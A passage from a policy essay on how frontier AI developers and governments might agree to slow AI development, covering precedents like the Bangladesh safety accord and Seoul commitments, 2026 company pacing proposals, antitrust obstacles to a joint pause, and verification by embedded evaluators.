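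The unions used this power in 2016, when they brought cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time. The names of the brands remain secret. In September 2017 the arbitrators in The Hague ruled that the cases could go ahead. Both brands settled within about four months, and one of them agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories.

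The threat of enforcement also kept some companies from signing. Walmart, Gap and other North American retailers objected to the legal risk and set up a separate program with weaker obligations in July 2013. The contract did not protect the signatories from government intervention either. A Bangladeshi court ordered the accord's local office to close in 2018, and after long negotiations a new national body took over its work in 2020.

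AI developers could sign a similar contract, and it might solve one problem that a treaty cannot, because Taiwan's TSMC could sign without China having to recognize Taiwan as a state. But the contract would need an outside party with a reason to enforce it, as the unions had, because developers that all wanted to relax a limit would not sue one another. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that a contract among competitors to hold back development could also raise questions under competition law.

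Arbitration might also be too slow. The two Bangladesh cases each took more than a year to settle, but in Gan's main example, a country that cheats catches up in 12 months or less. An order to pay damages would not undo a finished training run. An AI contract would need an arbitrator who could order a company to stop within days, and perhaps a cloud provider or chip supplier that had agreed in advance to cut the company off.

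### A public pledge to governments

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul, and four more joined later. The first sixteen included the leading American developers and one Chinese company, Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The pledge came less than seven months after the Bletchley summit, though companies and officials had already worked on similar promises to the White House in 2023.

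Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to describe which risks the company would consider intolerable, how it would test for them, and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The text commits both American and Chinese companies to restraint, but each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it.

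METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, so eight of the twenty had apparently missed the deadline. xAI published only a draft by the deadline, then missed its own date for the final version, which came out in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published details of the model's safety tests. Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking its commitments, which the company denied. No government has penalized a company under the Seoul text, and none has a legal basis to. Still, the pledge probably led several companies to write down policies sooner.

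Pledges can gain legal force when a government builds on them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that American companies have also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they signed the code.

| Form | Precedent | Who can enforce it | Against whom | Time to conclude |
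|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty duties passed on to companies | Chemical Weapons Convention | Other states, then each national government | States, then companies under national law | 150 months of talks |
| Twin agreements | Intelsat | Governments and operators, through arbitration | Governments under one text, operators under the other | 30 months of talks |
| Private contract | Bangladesh safety accord | Unions and brands, through arbitration and national courts | Companies that signed | 19 days after the disaster |
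| Public pledge | Seoul commitments | Nobody, in law | – | Under 7 months after the previous summit |

The two forms that took less than a year needed no action from a legislature and did not cover companies that declined to sign. The times are also measured from different starting points, which explains part of the gap between them.

### A forum that certifies countries and companies

By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both backed the idea of an international AI watchdog. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an international forum on AI standards on 17 June, at a lunch with heads of government at the G7 summit in France. In early July he set out the idea in the *Financial Times*, proposing a forum led by the United States that would include governments, independent technical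 experts and others. It would set standards, assess the risks of AI systems and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules," as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* says the forum would certify both countries and companies and reward them with access to frontier models and markets. That would be unusual, because states and companies would have to meet the rules of the same body. Companies would still not be parties to a treaty, but would be closer to applicants for a license. Altman wrote that the forum could act as a check on the AI labs.

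The heads of two other leading developers made more conventional proposals, for oversight within the United States. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a US federal agency that can block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later be required for selling in the American market.

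The main incentive in Altman's plan has a weakness. The companies the forum certified would also supply the models it offered as a reward. If OpenAI lost its certificate, the forum would have to do without OpenAI's models or overlook the loss. A country that lost access could download an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier. It is also hard to imagine a forum under American leadership refusing to certify the United States.

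China's place is uncertain too. After the G7 lunch, Lehane spoke of a space where "different democratic countries" could work together. A forum limited to democracies would exclude China, one of the two states that host frontier developers, so it could not replace a US–China agreement. It was also unclear whether the United States was willing to lead a stronger version. In late September, OpenAI was still calling on the United States to lead global work on technical standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that when Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for international safety standards on 23 September, the American representative opposed a global regulator and said that cooperation should focus on sharing good practice.

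### Should companies have a formal seat?

A company can make promises only about its own conduct. It cannot pass a law, stop a rival or send inspectors abroad. Its staff can also leave and start a new company, as OpenAI staff did when they founded Anthropic, and the new company would not be bound by the old one's promises.

A government can also overrule a company's commitments overnight. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to withdraw them for a time. If Anthropic had promised those models to the members of an international forum, it would have had to break the promise. A government could also order a company, perhaps for military reasons, to keep training during a pause the company had agreed to. The Chinese government has at least as much power over Chinese developers. A contract between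 American and Chinese companies would therefore last only as long as both governments tolerated it.

Another question is who gave companies the right to decide. Chesterman and Hall, who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, argue in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) that companies should be heard but should not set the terms on which humanity is governed, because schools, hospitals and workers everywhere will live with the results. Altman made a similar point in June, when he told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to TAG24's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman urges G7 leaders to "not cede responsibilities"*.

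The more practical worry is that companies would write rules that suit them. Large developers already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification, which smaller competitors lack. OpenAI's blueprint would make government tests of the most capable models mandatory, but the testers could only recommend changes, not block a release, according to the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI may have good reasons for preferring this, such as avoiding long delays. But the company should not decide the rule, because its own release dates would depend on it.

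Those who want companies included in an agreement reply that governments cannot manage without them. Companies own most of the chips, employ the people who understand the models, and learn of accidents first. The US government currently depends partly on their goodwill. It reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before release under a voluntary process, and Altman told Axios, in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), "But we of course did it." A company with less to gain from good relations with the government might have refused.

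These are strong reasons to consult companies, but weaker reasons to give them a vote. Governments obtained the chemical industry's knowledge without giving it a vote. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* records that companies sat alongside all 193 UN member states at the first Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026. The companies were heard but had no power over the outcome. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommends that governments accept the companies' offer to help write standards, on condition that governments oversee the work, civil society takes part and the results are enforceable. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Banks have no seat there, but they follow its standards because national regulators enforce them and because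 a country that ignores them risks being blacklisted.

Giving companies a vote would also slow the talks. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, warns governments against any plan that needs Altman's agreement, because the heads of AI companies would probably oppose the right plan. The earlier veto calculation supports this warning. If each party is 95 percent likely to accept a text, adding five companies to two governments cuts the chance of agreement from 90 percent to 70, and adding twelve cuts it to 49. Companies would probably be less than 95 percent likely to accept a limit on their main business.

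Adapting the Intelsat model could avoid these vetoes. The United States and China would sign a treaty that needed only their two ratifications to take effect, and each would require its developers to sign a companion contract on inspections, incident reports and the protection of trade secrets. The contracts could start first, so if a developer agreed to admit inspectors and its government allowed it, inspections could begin without waiting for legislatures to pass the law that would make them compulsory. For American chemical plants, that wait lasted almost three years.

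## Would a restraint deal among companies be faster?

AI companies can back each other's safety proposals within hours and sign a voluntary accord within weeks, but they have not shown that they can agree quickly on a limit. By early December 2026, no frontier developers had publicly committed to one another to train less.

### From statement to accord in 2026

In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The signatories were employees, so the statement did not commit any company to slow down.

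On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and alone. Altman agreed with Amodei's call within hours, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He also pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day.

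The White House accord followed on 29 September, when President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

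| Date in 2026 | Step | Time since Amodei's proposal | Limit on training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' statement | – | No |
| 12 Sept | Amodei's proposal, endorsed by three rivals | Same day | Suggested, without figures |
| 29 Sept | White House accord, six companies | 17 days | No |
| 30 Nov | Anthropic announces a training delay | 11 weeks | Yes, for one company |

Of these steps, the November delay came closest to a limit. Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to bring the model's behavior closer to what it intends. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier,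 during which it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable.

Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. On the day he published that idea, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called for a limit on how far AI may surpass people before its developers have proved their safeguards. A waiting period is fairly easy to measure, while a limit on capability depends on tests that the companies would have to agree on. So even the two companies that have called most openly for restraint would have to negotiate which kind of limit to adopt.

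Each company can admit evaluators or appoint a board committee without relying on its rivals, which makes these steps quick. A mutual pause requires much more. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June essay in which Anthropic set out the conditions. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The companies have not publicly settled any of these terms.

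### Why a joint pause may be illegal in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason," which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se," so good reasons are no defense. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output this way too, and a joint pause could count as one because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

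Safety may not be an adequate defense even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers argued that its members should not compete on price because competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward frontier AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from these companies. But a developer could spend years in court finding out, and would owe three times the damage it had caused if it lost.

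The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares several versions of this plan. If each developer decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute, but also no assurance that the others will stop. Developers could instead sign separate contracts with the same auditor, whose tests would trigger the pauses. That is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another's work. A formal agreement among the developers is the most reliable version, but it carries the most legal risk because the promises, notices and penalties that would make it work are also evidence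 of an unlawful agreement.

This legal problem also affects the private contract from the previous section. US courts generally will not enforce a contract that requires the parties to break competition law, so a company might face no penalty for leaving an unlawful pause.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay and before the companies had reached any accord, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argued that the companies had agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down, but they object to rivals doing so together. The claim may well fail, because public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement. But the suit shows that companies can be sued over very little coordination.

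### How the law could allow a pause

Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks among the companies or waive antitrust restrictions. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called the bid "moat-digging". He suspects that large companies want regulation and an exemption together to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

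Other officials were more open to narrow cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for coordination on safety, and that he offered to meet any developer with a concern. But the officials mostly meant exchanging technical information, such as warnings about vulnerabilities. The companies' existing cooperation against model copying fits this description. Talks about release dates or the pace of training are much closer to what cartels do.

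In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) examines four ways to reduce the legal risk, and he adds a fifth in his later article on pauses.

| Route | Who must act | What it would do | Main weakness for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Congress | Apply the rule of reason and end triple damages | The act now excludes agreements that restrict output |
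| Copy the 2015 exemption for sharing cyber threats | Congress | Protect exchanges of safety information | Sharing information is not the same as stopping work |
| Issue new guidelines on cooperation among competitors | Justice Department and FTC | Explain which safety agreements the agencies would accept | Does not bind courts or private plaintiffs |
| Ask for a business review | Justice Department | Give its view of one proposed agreement | Does not bind courts or private plaintiffs |
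| Require all developers to stop at a set threshold | Congress | Replace the agreement with a legal duty | Congress may take years, or never act |

Felstead would grant any permission to restrict output only for specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, and would make it temporary and open to review. That might cover a short pause after a failed test, but it would not suit an open-ended slowdown well, because the companies would limit their products for months or years without pointing to a particular fault.

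The two agency routes could be quick if officials wanted them to be. In March 2020, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer questions about joint projects against COVID-19 within seven days. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation among competitors in December 2024 but have since opened a public inquiry on the subject. However, state attorneys general and customers can still sue, whatever the federal agencies decide. A company with cautious lawyers might therefore wait for Congress, and the company agreement, which was meant to come before a law, would then take as long as the law itself.

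### European and Chinese competition law

European Union law is at least as explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment," a description that fits a training pause fairly well. It allows an exception if the companies can prove that their agreement improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

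In 1999 the European Commission set a precedent for such an exception when it approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. It counted both lower pollution and lower electricity bills as benefits. AI developers could argue that a pause similarly keeps a harmful product off the market. But the appliance makers continued to compete by offering better machines, whereas a pause at the frontier would stop companies from offering better models. Felstead notes that the EU also has a special exemption for joint research, based on the view that such research usually benefits consumers. This exemption would help companies run safety tests together more than it would help them agree to stop training.

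China's Anti-Monopoly Law bans competitors from agreeing to limit output or restrict the development of new technology. It exempts agreements that serve public interests such as environmental protection and disaster relief, if they do not severely restrict competition and consumers share the benefits. A safety pause might qualify, but the government's attitude would probably matter more than the law's wording. Beijing already requires security assessments of many public AI services. If it wanted Chinese developers to pause, it could order a pause without waiting for them to agree on one.

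Such an order might also protect the companies in American courts. In 2021 a US appeals court dismissed a price-fixing case against Chinese makers of vitamin C because Chinese law had required them to coordinate. A pause ordered by both governments would carry far less legal risk than one the companies arranged themselves.

### What a company gains by cheating

Suppose six companies agree to stop training for six months, and the company in last place is three months behind the leader. If that company secretly keeps training at its usual pace, it ends the pause three months ahead. Real gaps between companies are about that size. Amodei writes, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that paused alone for six weeks would lose about half of a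 three-month lead.

An agreement also becomes less reliable as more companies join. If each of six companies keeps its word with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that all six do so is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

For a 90 percent chance that all six companies comply, each would have to be just over 98 percent likely to comply. Longer pauses are less likely to hold. If each company has a 90 percent chance of complying in each six-month period, there is only about a 15 percent chance that all six comply for 18 months.

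Real companies would not decide independently. If each promises to stop only while the others do, a single violation releases the rest, and even a false rumor of one could end the pause. But evaluators working inside all six companies would make cheating riskier for each, and a violation by the weakest company might not matter much if that company stayed well behind the others. The 0.53 figure is therefore a reason to build good verification into a deal rather than a forecast of how often deals would fail.

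Verification is still weak. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its delayed training run or will see the new one. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. The post accepts that the company probably moved something, because Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its October share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Securities law may thus provide a small check on companies that sell shares to the public, but it would not stop a company from openly changing its mind.

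Embedded evaluators could do better, since they might see training schedules and computer records directly. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with them by the end of November. Evaluators could also help apply the 14-day rule, which exempts research on safety and security. Much of that research also makes models more useful, so someone has to judge whether a project is exempt, and at present the company does.

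Catching a violation helps only if a penalty follows. The other five companies could punish the violator by restarting their own training, but that would end the pause for everyone, as in Oye's example of twenty prisoners. A chip supplier or cloud provider could cut off only the violator, but if rivals organized the cutoff, that could raise questions under competition law.

### The companies and governments outside

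All six companies that signed the White House accord are American. Amodei's second step covers only companies in democratic countries, and his third leaves negotiating with China to governments. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it seeks Chinese cooperation on safety.

The absence of Chinese developers from the deal limits how long American companies would be willing to wait. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and the other recent estimates discussed earlier are four to eight months. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a joint American pause of a year would use up nearly all of that lead or put the Americans behind. Chinese developers would probably need longer than the lag suggests to catch up with leaders that had paused, but American companies could still cite the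 risk as a reason to resume early, and it would be hard to tell a real concern about China from an excuse.

Chinese companies could in principle sign the same text as American ones, as Zhipu did in Seoul. But unlike the Seoul commitments, a shared limit would require American or neutral evaluators to work inside Chinese companies, and Chinese or neutral ones inside American companies. Both governments would object on security grounds, so talks among companies would quickly become talks between governments.

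Governments can also impose restraint without a company's consent, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June. A law setting a waiting period for all frontier developers in the country would cover unwilling companies and remove most of the antitrust problem. Amodei now argues that only a legal mandate can ensure every company complies, according to Ya Libnan.

### How well companies have kept earlier promises

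*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises that the Biden administration obtained from 2023 onward. The average score was 53 percent, which matches the 0.53 calculated above only by coincidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights, the promise most relevant to theft, was only 17 percent.

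These scores are based on what the companies had made public, so they may understate what the companies did, especially on security, where secrecy can be sensible. But rivals in a restraint agreement would have the same problem, because they could not count on work that a company did not disclose. The White House promises were also far easier to keep than a training limit would be, and no company had to give up a model to keep them.

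Anthropic's own policy history is a more direct test. In 2023 the company promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

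That is a serious argument, and also the usual one for not disarming first. It implies that a promise to pause is most likely to fail when competition is closest, which is when a pause would be most valuable. It also explains why Anthropic now favors a joint or legal limit over one it adopts alone. In June the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

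Yet nine months after removing its pledge, Anthropic did delay a training run on its own. The company seems willing to accept a short delay whose length it controls, but not to commit in advance to a long one. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic kept releasing products during this period, with one major release ten days after the first essay and two more in November. The delay may still hurt the company, because its next model will be late. So far, though, the delay hasn't shown whether Anthropic would hold back a product it was ready to sell.

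### Company agreements as a first step toward law

Supporters of company agreements can point to the months they save. Anthropic had evaluators at work less than twelve weeks after it proposed them, without a new law or any rival's consent. If other developers do the same, lawmakers can see which records evaluators need, what access costs and how companies protect their secrets. The 14-day wait could also show how much a longer one would slow research. Congress would then write rules from experience, and Washington would have a working system to describe to Beijing. The White House accord might serve the same purpose, since its audits could later become legal requirements.

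This approach also avoids most of the antitrust risk, as long as each company acts alone until the law requires them all to act. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's advice to companies, notes that companies can embed evaluators without coordinating with competitors, whereas agreeing on the speed of development requires coordination. The companies can therefore prepare to verify a limit before anyone has the authority to impose one.

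Critics doubt that the second step will follow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the AI industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself while it competes for customers and investors. He also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because bank supervisors are backed by a government that can punish violations. An AI evaluator who finds a violation can report it, but the company decides what to do next.

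The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also objects that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, is partly funded by a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Neither fact proves that the evaluators would hide a problem. A public agency that chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on all developers would be easier to trust.

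Others worry that the companies will write the eventual law to suit themselves. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the evaluator pledge as a way of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a burden first and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, similarly complains that large companies can absorb fixed costs that startups cannot. A rule that applied only above a high level of computing power would address much of this concern, because few startups train models of that size. But it would not cover smaller models that people can download and alter, which some safety advocates also consider dangerous.

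The record up to early December partly supports the critics. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had passed no new law on the pace of AI development, even though several of the companies that such a law would restrain were asking for one. A voluntary accord may even have made a law seem less urgent by letting the government and the companies show that they had acted. Congress could guard against this by giving the accord an end date, after which its audits would become compulsory unless lawmakers chose something else. Congress would need to vote only once, but it would have to do so before the companies had a model they badly wanted to release.
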